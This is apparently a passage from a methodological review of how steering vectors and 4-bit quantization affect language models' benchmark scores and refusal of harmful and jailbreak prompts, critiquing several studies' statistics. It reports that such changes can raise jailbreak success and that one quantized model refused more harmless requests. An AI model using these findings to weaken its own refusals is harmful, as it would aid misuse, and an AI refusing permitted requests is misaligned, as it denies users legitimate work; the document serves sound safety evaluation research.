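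### A steering study with a baseline below chance

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) includes a capability check on a model at the floor. Li, Fastowski and colleagues steered six chat models towards and away from behaviours such as sycophancy. Depending on the behaviour, this raised the success rate of jailbreak attacks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. To check that they hadn't simply damaged the models, they ran MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with no answer options. They tested three of the behaviours, steering in both directions, which gives six steered scores for each model on each test. All figures in the table are percentages.

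| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, steered | TriviaQA, unsteered | TriviaQA, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 33.7 | 32.6 to 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6 | 51.1 to 56.0 | 47.0 | 43.3 to 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6 | 66.5 to 67.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1 | 42.9 to 58.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2 | 75.0 to 78.4 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 81.1 to 81.4 | 64.2 | 64.2 |

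Li and colleagues describe performance as "virtually unchanged" and conclude that steering preserves general capabilities. The Gemma result on MMLU can't support that conclusion. The unsteered model already scored 3 points below chance, so a loss of capability could not have lowered its score meaningfully.

Gemma-7b-it, the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, had probably learned many of the answers. Google's *Model Page* lists an MMLU score of 64.3% for the base model it was made from. Instruction training can lower a benchmark score, but it is unlikely to erase that much knowledge. Gemma-7b-it also answered a third of the TriviaQA questions correctly in Li and colleagues' own test, where blind guessing would score about zero.

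The way Gemma writes its answers is a more likely cause. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) scored the same model on MMLU in two ways. It scored 30.2% when its answer was taken to be the letter with the highest first-token probability, and 50.8% when its answer was read from its written reply. The results differed on 56.8% of the questions, largely because Gemma usually begins its reply with "Answer:" and gives the letter afterwards. Mistral-7B, which normally starts with the letter, scored 53.2% and 53.6%.

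The lack of any movement supports the same conclusion. If Gemma had been guessing, steering would probably have changed some of the guesses and moved the score by a few tenths of a point. A score of exactly 22.0% in all seven conditions is what we would expect if the model chose the same letter nearly every time, or if the scoring program failed in the same way throughout. Models often choose one letter for most questions. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) reports that 17 models, 65% of those tested, mostly or only chose A when scored by their first token. But Li and colleagues don't give their scoring method for MMLU or the number of questions, so the cause is uncertain.

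Oddly, Qwen2.5 7B scored 20 points lower on MMLU than the 3B model from the same family, and one kind of steering raised its score by 12.3 points. The steering may have pushed the model's replies into a form that the scoring program could read, since it probably didn't teach the model any facts. On TriviaQA, steering changed the scores of all four Qwen models by less than a tenth of a point, possibly because it wasn't active during that test.

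All six of Llama's steered scores were below the baseline on both tests, and the largest drop on MMLU was 8.5 points. The description "typically below 5%" fits most of the table, but not Llama.

None of this undermines the paper's main finding that steering can make jailbreaks more successful, since a badly damaged model would struggle to write usable harmful instructions. The falls in attack success are easier to confuse with damage, but Li and colleagues have better evidence on this than MMLU scores. They had a judge mark incomprehensible replies separately, and these made up less than 5% of replies in nearly every experiment.

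### What a near-floor test can still show

A test with a baseline near the floor can still show improvement. If fine-tuning raised a model's GSM8K score from 4% to 12%, the change would be easy to detect on the full test set. Researchers would still have to check that the model hadn't merely learned the answer format.

A baseline near the floor can also show a loss if there are enough questions. If the model that solves 53 of 1,319 problems lost 27 of those 53 and gained no new ones, chance would produce a result that extreme only once in about 130 million tries. The test is much more useful for proving serious damage than for ruling it out.

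A model with a baseline near the floor on one test may have a higher baseline on another. Gemma's TriviaQA score started at 33.7%, well above the floor, and fell by at most 1.1 points. That is modest evidence that steering did little harm to its factual recall, and it would be stronger with the number of questions and a confidence interval. It is not evidence about Gemma's ability to reason through a problem.

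### Getting off the floor

Before replacing a test, researchers should find out why the baseline is low. The model may know the answers but fail to give them in the expected form, or it may fail to finish. One heavily compressed copy of Qwen3-4B scored 9.17% on GSM8K in Malandrino's tests, but 999 of its 1,319 answers reached the token limit, mostly because the model was repeating itself. On multiple-choice tests, researchers can count how often the model picks each letter and then shuffle the options. A model that knows the answer should still pick it after it moves to a different letter.

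Changing the question format can also help. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for evaluating language models, distinguishes two formats. In the letter format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. In the cloze format, it sees only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each option. Small models without instruction training often can't use the letter format and do better with cloze, while stronger models do better with letters. Published scores for Llama3-8B on one science test are 60.2% in the cloze format and about 79% in the letter format.

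A change of format can also lower the baseline. After finding that Cloe nearly always answered A, Malik and colleagues switched to a form of cloze scoring. This lowered the original model's MMLU score from 44.7% to 27.0%, leaving almost no room to detect a loss. They got a clearer answer by training a simple classifier to predict the right option from each model's internal activations. It was correct 43.8% of the time with the original model and about 26% with Cloe, which suggests that Cloe really had lost the knowledge.

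*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a family of open models, follows the OLMES practice of running most multiple-choice tests in both formats and keeping the better score. In a capability cost check, researchers should choose the format from the baseline's scores alone and use it for both versions. If each version gets its own best format, the comparison no longer holds the test constant and could hide a real loss of the ability to answer in one format.

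If the model really can't do the task, an easier benchmark will be more informative. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the information a question provides about ability as a²P(1−P), where P is the probability of a correct answer and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. For a given a, this is greatest when P is 0.5, and a question the model solves half the time provides as much information as 6.5 questions it solves 4% of the time. With random guessing among four options, the most informative success rate rises to about 68%, because some right answers are luck.

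Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati's task has adjustable difficulty, so for each model they chose the level farthest from the floor and ceiling, which was 64 updates for Qwen, 16 for Mistral-7B and 8 for Phi-3.5-mini. Researchers should use the baseline results to choose the level before they see results from the changed model. An easier test may also measure a different ability. For example, a model that can still add two numbers after steering may have lost the ability to plan a six-step solution.

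**Questions the baseline reliably solves.** Researchers can also collect the few problems the model solves and check whether it still solves them after the intervention. This risks regression to the mean, because the model will have solved some of those problems by luck and will fail most of those on a retest. Suppose a model always solves 40 problems and has a one-in-ten chance on each of another 130. In a single run it will get about 53 right, 13 of them by luck. If researchers retest those 53 after a harmless intervention, the model will solve about 41 and will seem to have lost more than a fifth of its ability.

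Choosing the settings for activation capping carried the same risk. Malandrino used 2,280 MMLU questions to decide which parts of a compressed model to store more precisely. One choice raised the score by 3.12 points on those questions but by only 1.55 on the other 11,762.

To avoid this, researchers should choose the problems with one set of runs and measure a new baseline with another. If the model always picks its most probable token, repeated runs will mostly give the same answers, so researchers should vary the wording or the worked examples instead. When a model scores near the floor on a multiple-choice test, most of its correct answers are luck. By the formula for guessing, a model that scores 30% on MMLU got more than three-quarters of its correct answers by luck. If researchers kept only the questions it answers correctly with the options in three different orders, about 8% of the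 test would remain, and the model would be answering roughly four-fifths of those without guessing.

A set of problems that the model already solves reliably can show losses but almost no gains, so it can't measure the net capability cost. The set may also be too small to rule out a modest loss. If a model still solves all 40 of its reliable problems, a true loss of up to 7% of such problems would be consistent with that result.

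Researchers can also measure the probability the model assigns to a correct solution or a passage of ordinary text. This can reveal damage that accuracy misses when every answer is wrong. For example, accuracy will almost certainly stay at zero if an intervention lowers the probability of the right solution from one in a thousand to one in a million.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on models in development. They divided the spread of scores among similar models by the random variation in one model's score near the end of training. A higher ratio means the benchmark separates better models from worse ones more reliably. On GSM8K, the ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 when they scored models by the probability assigned to the correct solution instead of the accuracy of the final answer.

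But a model can get better at predicting text and worse at a particular task. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed Pythia-160M, a small research model, through its training. For a time, the model did worse than chance at choosing which of two names correctly completed a sentence, while its predictions of ordinary text improved at every checkpoint. Malandrino found that, of two compressed copies of Qwen3-4B, the one that predicted text better scored 4.8 points lower on MMLU.

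This method can also miss the damage that steering does during long answers, because the model only reads a finished text instead of writing one. Safety training may also make the reference text less probable just by changing the model's style. When accuracy is near zero, the method is a useful addition to tests in which the model has to solve something, but it is a poor replacement for them.

A larger, more capable model will usually have a higher baseline on the same test, but the result then applies to that model, and the smaller one may respond differently. With one type of jailbreak, Li and colleagues' steering changed the attack success rate by an average of 1.4 points on the 3B Qwen model and 12.7 points on the 32B one. A larger model may also fit on the available hardware only as a 4-bit copy, and rounding the weights can lower the baseline, as it did for Mistral-7B.

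## What 4-bit quantization does to abilities and to refusal

Researchers often run large models as 4-bit copies to save memory. Rounding the weights this coarsely usually reduces a model's abilities slightly, but occasionally by a lot. It can also make the model refuse requests more or less often.

### How 4-bit rounding works

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Using the same 16 values for a whole model would be far too crude, so quantization programs divide the weights into small groups, typically of 32 to 128, and fit a separate set of values to each group. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, give the standard formula, which for 4 bits is

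$$\hat{w} = s\,(q - z), \qquad q = \text{clip}\!\left(\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s} + z\right),\; 0,\; 15\right)$$

Here w is the original weight, ŵ is the rounded one, and q is the stored whole number, which the clip function keeps between 0 and 15. The scale s is the distance between neighbouring rounded values, and z is the stored number that represents zero.

For example, suppose a group of eight weights runs from −0.30 to 0.45, a range of 0.75. Four bits can represent 16 values, which have 15 gaps between them, so the step size s is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05. The lowest weight is six steps below zero, so the zero point z is 6.

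| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original weight** | −0.30 | −0.11 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| **Stored number** | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 15 |
| **Rounded weight** | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| **Error** | 0 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |

No weight moves by more than half a step, or 0.025, but the step size depends on the most extreme weights. If the largest weight were 1.20 instead of 0.45, the step would double to 0.10, and the weights −0.04, 0.01 and 0.03 would all become zero. Small groups limit how many weights one outlier can distort. The number of bits matters even more, since 2 bits allow only four values and five of the original eight weights would become zero.

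Each group also stores a scale and a zero point. With groups of 64 weights and 16 bits for each number, this adds half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" copy uses 4.5 bits per weight and saves 72% of the memory. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) cites a study that puts the saving at up to 75%, enough to run a 70-billion-parameter model on 40 GB of graphics memory.

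Plain rounding, the method above, treats every weight alike. The other common 4-bit methods are each designed to protect something in particular. NF4 is designed for weights that mostly lie close to zero. It divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its group, then rounds the result to one of 16 fixed values between −1 and 1. These values are about 0.08 apart near zero and 0.3 apart at the ends, so the many small weights get smaller errors than the few large ones.

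GPTQ is designed to keep each layer's output close to the original. It runs sample text through the model, rounds a layer's weights in turn, and adjusts the weights not yet rounded to cancel the error so far. Suppose the weights 0.03 and 0.08 in the example always multiply the same number. Their sum is 0.11, but plain rounding raises both weights and makes it 0.15. GPTQ would round 0.03 up to 0.05, subtract the extra 0.02 from the other weight, and round the resulting 0.06 down to 0.05, giving a sum of 0.10.

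AWQ also uses sample text, but to find the weights that multiply the largest activations, where rounding errors do the most harm. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales the activations down to match. For example, AWQ might double a weight of 0.03 to 0.06, which rounds to 0.05, and halve the activations. The effective weight would then be 0.025, reducing the error from 0.02 to 0.005.

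Quantization methods such as GPTQ and AWQ don't always beat plain rounding. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared them on Llama-3.2-3B. GPTQ moved the weights by 11.1% and plain rounding by 9.3%, which makes sense because GPTQ protects outputs instead of weights. But the GPTQ copy was also slightly worse than the plainly rounded copy at predicting the original model's replies, while the AWQ copy was slightly better. Kaya's GPTQ copy of another model, Qwen2.5-3B, was too broken to use.

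### Knowledge and arithmetic

Quantization damages a model's abilities slowly down to 4 bits and very quickly below that. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, used GPTQ to make copies of Llama-3.1-8B at several precisions and tested each on all of MMLU and GSM8K. The table also shows how much of the 16-bit model's skill each copy lost, with MMLU scores corrected for guessing.

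| Weights | MMLU | MMLU skill lost | GSM8K | GSM8K skill lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 63.4% | – | 56.8% | – |
| 4-bit | 61.4% | 5% | 51.3% | 10% |
| 3-bit | 49.1% | 37% | 10.2% | 82% |
| 2-bit | 24.2% | all | 1.0% | 98% |

The 4-bit losses of 2.0 and 5.5 points are too large to be due to chance with this many questions, even if churn was high. They are about as large as the capability losses that many papers on steering and safety training report.

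Quantization hurt performance on GSM8K more than on MMLU at both 4 and 3 bits, probably because errors build up over a written solution, as they do with steering. The difference was larger at 3 bits, where the model kept nearly two-thirds of its MMLU skill but could barely do arithmetic.

Zhou and colleagues argue that 4-bit and 2-bit copies fail in different ways. They had each copy complete simple factual statements, such as one naming a country's capital. When a 4-bit copy got one wrong, the right answer was usually still among its five most probable next words. In 2-bit copies, the right answer fell to a rank in the thousands, and the model produced common words like "the". The researchers then copied activations from the 16-bit model into the quantized ones at an important early point. This made the right answer much more probable in the 4-bit copy, so the later layers could still use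 good information, but it had little effect in the 2-bit copy.

This fits the collapse in the table. At 2 bits, Llama's GSM8K solutions became strings of meaningless numbers and repeated phrases. Rounding only the first two of the model's 32 layers to 2 bits cut its accuracy to 42% on factual questions that both the 16-bit and 4-bit versions answered correctly.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to repair the 4-bit copies. Keeping the first two layers at 8 bits restored 68% of the facts that Llama got right at 16 bits but wrong at 4. That figure overstates the repair's effect, because they had picked facts that one particular copy missed, and almost any other copy would get some right. An ordinary 4-bit AWQ copy, with no repair, got 28% of them right.

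The 4-bit Llama missed 2,116 (27%) of the 7,777 facts that the 16-bit model had completed correctly, although its MMLU score fell by only 2 points. The count leaves out any facts that only the 4-bit model completed correctly. Completing a sentence with exactly the right word is also harder than picking the answer from MMLU's four options, and a model that has become less certain of an answer can often still pick it.

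### Open-ended answers

Twagirayezu and Mitra conclude that multiple-choice tests understate the damage that users of a 4-bit model would notice. They tested five medical and general models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, quantized to 8 and 4 bits with GPTQ. The three models that could hold a conversation also answered 150 open-ended questions from HealthBench, which scores replies against criteria that doctors wrote. MedQA is a four-option test based on the US medical licensing exam. All scores in the table are percentages.

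| Model | MedQA, 16-bit | MedQA, 4-bit | HealthBench, 16-bit | HealthBench, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3 | 53.1 | 49.4 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 | 58.9 | 23.6 | 22.9 |
| Med42-8B | 61.0 | 56.9 | 30.0 | 32.8 |

Llama shows the pattern clearly. Its score on MedQA, a multiple-choice test, hardly moved, but its score on HealthBench, which is open-ended, fell by 11 points. Qwen barely changed on either test, and Med42 did worse on MedQA and better on HealthBench, so the conclusion rests mostly on Llama.

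Even Llama's result is uncertain, because each model graded its own HealthBench answers. The 4-bit Llama may have written worse answers or graded them more harshly. Twagirayezu and Mitra suspect that a change in grading explains Med42's apparent improvement. Having one fixed model grade all the answers would settle whether Llama's answers got worse. At 8 bits, Llama's score fell by less than 2 points.

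Some of the study's other headline results are weaker. The largest multiple-choice loss was on MedMCQA, a four-option test drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, where a 4-bit copy of the medical model BioMistral-7B lost 19.7% of its score. But it fell from 21.3% to 17.1%, and both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. In another experiment, the researchers gave GPTQ medical questions as its sample text. Med42's 4-bit score on MedMCQA rose from 26.0% to 56.1%, while its MedQA score fell from 56.9% to 26.6%. Rounding the weights differently can't have taught the model that much medicine, which suggests that the scores depended heavily on how the models wrote their answers.

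The tests of reasoning models are more convincing, because the models write long answers to questions that have a definite right answer. Lotfi and colleagues tested five such models on GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA, a set of AIME competition problems and the programming test LiveCodeBench. The table shows the change in the average score, in percentage points. All the models except QwQ-32B learned to reason by imitating a larger one, DeepSeek-R1.

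| Model | 16-bit average | 4-bit GPTQ | 4-bit AWQ | 3-bit GPTQ | 3-bit AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 48.5 | −3.3 | −2.2 | −10.7 | −19.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 63.5 | +1.6 | −1.3 | −7.5 | −6.2 |
| Llama 8B | 61.3 | −0.8 | −3.2 | −11.6 | −14.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 70.7 | +2.0 | −0.3 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −6.4 | −6.1 |

At 4 bits most of the changes are small, and the two gains are probably due to chance, since the models' outputs were partly random and some of the tests are short. At 3 bits every model lost at least 4 points.

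Models that lost more accuracy also tended to write longer chains of thought. The most extreme case was the 1.5B model with 3-bit AWQ weights, whose average answer on MATH-500 grew from about 5,200 tokens to 23,400 while its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%. Lotfi and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the wrong answers by cause, after checking that it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. In 139 of the 265 failures, the model reached the right answer at some point but then kept reconsidering and never settled on it. The 16-bit model did this 19 times.

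They suggest that rounding matters most where the model is already unsure what to write next. Those are often the points where it might write "wait" or "but" and start again. In mathematical steps the model is usually sure of the next symbol, and rounding rarely changes it. To test this, the researchers made 50 such words less likely. The 3-bit model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose 14 points to 61.2%, and its answers became much shorter. They reported the result for the penalty strength that worked best, which exaggerates the benefit somewhat, but the gain is too large to be explained that way, so much of the model's apparent loss of mathematical ability was a failure to stop writing.

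This effect is much weaker at 4 bits but can still distort a capability check. With 4-bit GPTQ weights, the 1.5B model's average GSM8K answer grew from 2,664 tokens to 3,979, while its accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. A 4,000-token cap would have cut off many more answers from the 4-bit model than from the original, making the accuracy loss look far worse.

### Do larger models lose less?

Many researchers believe larger models tolerate rounding better, and the results above partly support this. The smallest reasoning model lost the most at 4 bits with GPTQ and at 3 bits with AWQ. The difference between model sizes can be larger at 2 bits. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), a 2-bit copy of Qwen3-32B scored 65.0%, while a 2-bit copy of Qwen3-8B scored 17.2% and got stuck in loops on 90% of its answers.

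The advantage looks larger on some tests than on others. The next table compares Lotfi and colleagues' smallest and largest models with 3-bit GPTQ weights.

| Test | Qwen 1.5B | Points lost | QwQ-32B | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.2 → 76.1 | 8.1 | 95.7 → 95.4 | 0.3 |
| MATH-500 | 85.6 → 71.6 | 14.0 | 97.2 → 96.8 | 0.4 |
| AIME | 24.4 → 8.9 | 15.5 | 76.7 → 64.4 | 12.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.5 → 6.3 | 11.2 | 62.3 → 50.4 | 11.9 |
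| GPQA | 30.8 → 26.3 | 4.5 | 63.1 → 56.1 | 7.0 |

The 32B model seems almost unaffected on GSM8K and MATH-500, but its scores there are near the ceiling, which can hide a loss. It lost about 12 points on the competition and programming problems. It also lost more than the small model on GPQA, where the small model started only 6 points above chance and so had little room to fall.

Larger models still seem to lose less from 4-bit rounding. On LiveCodeBench the small model's score fell by 64% and the large model's by 19%, and the large model's loss is also smaller in log-odds. But the advantage is much smaller than it appears on GSM8K, and someone who tested a large 4-bit model only on easy problems could wrongly conclude that rounding had no effect.

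Factors other than size also matter. Llama 8B lost about twice as much at 3 bits as Qwen 7B, which is almost the same size. In Zhou and colleagues' test of factual recall, the 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B missed 27% of the facts it had known, while 4-bit copies of Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each missed about 12%. Llama and Mistral were most sensitive to rounding in their first few layers, while the sensitivity of Qwen and Gemma was about the same across layers. Training may matter too. QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost slightly more at 3 bits than the 14B Qwen model, which learned by imitation, but the two models also differ in size, so the cause is unclear.

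A software fault can outweigh all of this, as it probably did for the 4-bit Llama-3.3-70B in Kübler and colleagues' tests.

### Refusal in three small models

Someone who runs a safety experiment on a 4-bit copy also needs to know whether the copy refuses the same requests as the original. Kaya studied this in November 2026 with 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, three small chat models. The main copies used plain rounding in groups of 64 weights.

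The study tested each model in two settings. In the first, the model received 562 harmful requests and continued a reply that already began with a few cooperative words. This tests how easily the model can be led to comply. In the second, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself. Another language model judged whether each reply did what the request asked.

Kaya first measured how much the judged results change when nothing important has changed. Running the same 16-bit Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B twice gave identical text. An 8-bit copy predicts ordinary text almost as well as the original, yet most of its replies were worded differently, and the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of the harmful requests, depending on the model. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful replies moved by only about one percentage point. As with churn on a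 benchmark, the relevant measure at 4 bits is the net change and whether it is larger than at 8 bits.

By that standard, two of the three models changed, in opposite directions. When given the start of a reply, Qwen2.5-3B responded harmfully to 18.0% of requests at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits. Llama-3.2-3B did not change in that setting, but it complied with fewer jailbreak prompts at 4 bits (34.8%) than at 16 bits (45.0%). Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either setting.

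The 4-bit copy of Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, against 9.5% before rounding), while its refusals of ordinary safe requests stayed the same. Rounding seems to have made the model more likely to refuse that style of writing, not better at recognising harm, so it would be wrong to say that it made Llama safer.

The direction of Qwen2.5-3B's change is better established than its size. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand without knowing which copy had written each reply. Using these labels, the increase was 19.4 points (interval 6 to 33) instead of 6.2. The two sets of labels differed mainly on replies that reached the 128-token limit just as the model was starting to comply. Kaya was the only human labeller, so it would be useful for others to repeat the labelling with longer replies.

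The Llama result is stronger because Kaya found it on one set of 200 prompts and then tested it on 400 new ones. The drop shrank from 14.5 points to 10.3 but was still clear. Qwen3-4B seemed to become 10 points more compliant on the first set, but on the new prompts the increase shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. If Kaya had stopped at the first set, he would have reported a third change that may not exist.

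### Testing the rounding error itself

These shifts have two possible explanations. Refusal may be fragile, so that any disturbance of the weights as large as 4-bit rounding pushes a given model in the same direction, or the direction may depend on the pattern of rounding errors. Kaya distinguished between these explanations by building models whose weights were disturbed by the same amount but in other patterns.

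In the group of eight weights from earlier, for example, rounding moved the weight 0.03 up to 0.05, an error of +0.02. A mirror-image model reverses every error, so this weight becomes 0.01. A half-strength model halves the errors, making it 0.04, and a double-strength model doubles them, making it 0.07. A shuffled model keeps the same errors but assigns them to different weights in the group. Kaya also made models with random errors of the same overall size. The table shows how far each model moved from the 16-bit original, in percentage points.

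| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Errors at half strength | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Errors at double strength | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Errors reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Reversing the rounding errors seemed to reverse Llama's shift towards refusing, and random errors of the same size produced shifts that averaged near zero. The reversed results aren't significant on their own, but both are clearly different from the results for the real 4-bit copies. Kaya concludes that the shifts depend on the specific rounding error, not just its size.

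The six random versions of Llama ranged from 7.3 points less compliant to 6.5 points more. The real 4-bit copy moved further than any of them, but with only six to compare, it could be an unusually large draw from the same distribution. The results suggest that any disturbance of this size can shift refusal by several points, and that nobody can predict in which direction. They don't show that rounding errors are especially harmful to refusal.

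Results for other 4-bit formats are consistent with this. AWQ raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies by 4.8 percentage points but left Llama's compliance about the same. Q4_K_M, a popular format for running models on personal computers, didn't shift either model significantly. A finer version of plain rounding did shift Qwen2.5-3B, even though it uses as many bits per weight as Q4_K_M, so file size alone doesn't explain the difference.

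General measures of quality didn't predict changes in refusal. The half-strength version of Llama predicted the original's harmless replies almost perfectly, yet it was already 5.8 points less compliant. Qwen2.5-3B's predictions degraded more in MXFP4, another 4-bit format, than in any other usable copy, but its rate of harmful replies barely changed. Kaya didn't run a benchmark such as GSM8K, which might predict refusal better. The study also didn't cover models larger than 4 billion parameters or NF4 copies made with bitsandbytes, which many safety researchers use.

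### Why audits of refusal disagree

Larger surveys of quantized models appear to conflict. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at three precisions and six temperatures (higher temperatures make word choice more random). They collected about 322,000 responses and had six models judge them. On seven of the nine models, attacks succeeded no more often at 4 bits (with AWQ) than at 16 bits. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model at 16 bits, where the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal call ordinary quantization "usually safety-neutral" and think high temperatures are the greater risk.

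*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 versions of six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In nine versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points while the quality of ordinary answers fell by no more than 2. Seven of those nine were among the 11 versions made with 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ. In the worst case, a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, refusals fell by 68 points. Kadadekar concludes that good quality scores can't justify skipping direct safety tests.

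The rule for "quality" flagged only drops, which makes the result look a little worse than it is. The main measure was how closely answers matched reference texts, and this score rose by more than 2 points in four of the nine versions, including by 8.5 in the Llama-3.2-1B copy. Rounding shouldn't improve a model that much, so a rule that also covered large gains would have flagged these four. In the other five, quality stayed within 2 points in either direction and refusals still fell by 12 to 23 points, enough to support the conclusion.

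In Twagirayezu and Mitra's study, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B lost less than a point on every multiple-choice test, but it refused only 30.7% of harmful medical requests, down from 37.3%. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou found the same problem in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* when, instead of a model's weights, they rounded the activations it stores from earlier tokens. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

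These findings are compatible with Prasad and Pal's. Rounding can make a few models much easier to attack without making most of them any easier, in which case a summary across models will look reassuring. A lower attack success rate isn't necessarily an improvement either, since Llama also refused more harmless requests.

Two studies of Llama-3.2-3B are harder to reconcile. In Kadadekar's audit, the AWQ and GPTQ copies refused 23 and 21 points less often than the baseline. In Kaya's, the AWQ copy was about as compliant as the original, and the GPTQ copy was 5 points less compliant. The results may differ partly because the studies tested different copies. Copies made with the same method but different sample text contain different rounding errors and, on Kaya's evidence, may change refusal rates in different directions.

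The software may explain more of it. Kaya compared each copy with a 16-bit original in the same program. Kadadekar used one program for AWQ, another for GPTQ and a third for the formats meant for personal computers. In that third group, no copy at 4 bits or above changed refusal by more than 3 points, according to the model that judged the replies. If the programs presented prompts differently, that difference, rather than rounding, could have caused some of the large losses with AWQ and GPTQ. Singh's experiment with the chat template shows that this is a realistic concern.

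Studies also define refusal differently. Kadadekar measured refusal in one 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B in two ways, by searching for typical refusal phrases and by having a language model judge the replies, and the two refusal rates were 65 points apart. A second judge model agreed with the first on 90% of replies and confirmed all the worrying cases, so the main findings don't depend on which model did the judging. But a study that relied on phrases alone could easily report a different result from one that used a judge.

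The measured effect of quantization also depends on the prompts. In Kaya's tests, Qwen2.5-3B became more harmful only when its reply had been started for it, and Llama-3.2-3B became less compliant only when it wrote the whole reply. An audit that used only one of these settings would have missed one of the changes.

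## Why 4-bit checkpoints confound claims about larger models

Safety researchers often develop an intervention on small models and then test whether the results hold on a large one. They can run the small models at 16 bits, but a 70-billion-parameter model often fits on their hardware only as a 4-bit copy. They find that this copy loses less capability from the intervention than the small models did, and conclude that the capability loss disappears with scale.

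The large model in this design differs from the small ones in both size and precision, so the comparison can't show which difference reduced the capability cost.

### Separating size from precision

Let C(size, precision) be the capability cost of an intervention, with the baseline and the modified model both run at the stated precision. The usual design compares C(large, 4) with C(small, 16). Subtracting and adding C(small, 4) splits the difference into two parts:

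$$C(\text{large},4)-C(\text{small},16)=\underbrace{\bigl[C(\text{large},4)-C(\text{small},4)\bigr]}_{\text{scale effect at 4 bits}}+\underbrace{\bigl[C(\text{small},4)-C(\text{small},16)\bigr]}_{\text{precision effect in the small model}}$$

Both parts contain C(small, 4), which the study never measured. It is the easiest of the missing measurements to make, because the team can run a small model at 4 bits on hardware it already has.

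The scores in this example are invented:

| Model | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 16-bit | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| Small, 4-bit | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| Large, 4-bit | 88 | 86 | 2 |

Without the middle row, the cost seems to fall from 8 points to 2 as the model grows. The middle row shows that 5 points of that fall come from precision and 1 from size. Leaving it out can also understate the larger model's advantage. If the small 4-bit copy had lost 12 points, size would have accounted for a 10-point fall, but the original comparison would still have shown a fall of 6.

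The middle row answers the question only for 4-bit models. A claim about 16-bit models also requires C(large, 16). If that is 7 points in the example, size makes little difference at 16 bits either. If it is 1 point, the claim that the cost nearly vanishes is right for 16-bit models. The scale effect is the same at both precisions only if rounding changes the cost by the same amount in both models, and there is no general reason to expect that.

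Comparing two costs also takes more data than measuring one. At Singh's typical churn of 7.7%, each cost measured on the full GSM8K test has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The difference between two models' costs has a standard error of about 1.1 points and a 90% interval of ±1.8 points, assuming the chance errors are independent. With 200 problems, the interval is ±4.6 points, so a study that small couldn't establish that a cost had fallen from 5 points to 1, even if every model ran at the same precision.

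### Steering at three precisions

Bhandari and Wade directly measured how precision affects activation steering. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each at 16-bit, 8-bit (INT8) and 4-bit (NF4) precision. They steered all four models towards longer or shorter reasoning, and all but Gemma towards positive or negative sentiment. They repeated each combination five times, each time with new examples for building the steering vector and a new sample of about 200 GSM8K problems.

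Each copy got a vector built from its own activations, so the experiment includes any damage that rounding does to the vector. That damage was small. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was at least 0.989 between the 8-bit and 16-bit vectors and at least 0.945 between the 4-bit and 16-bit vectors.

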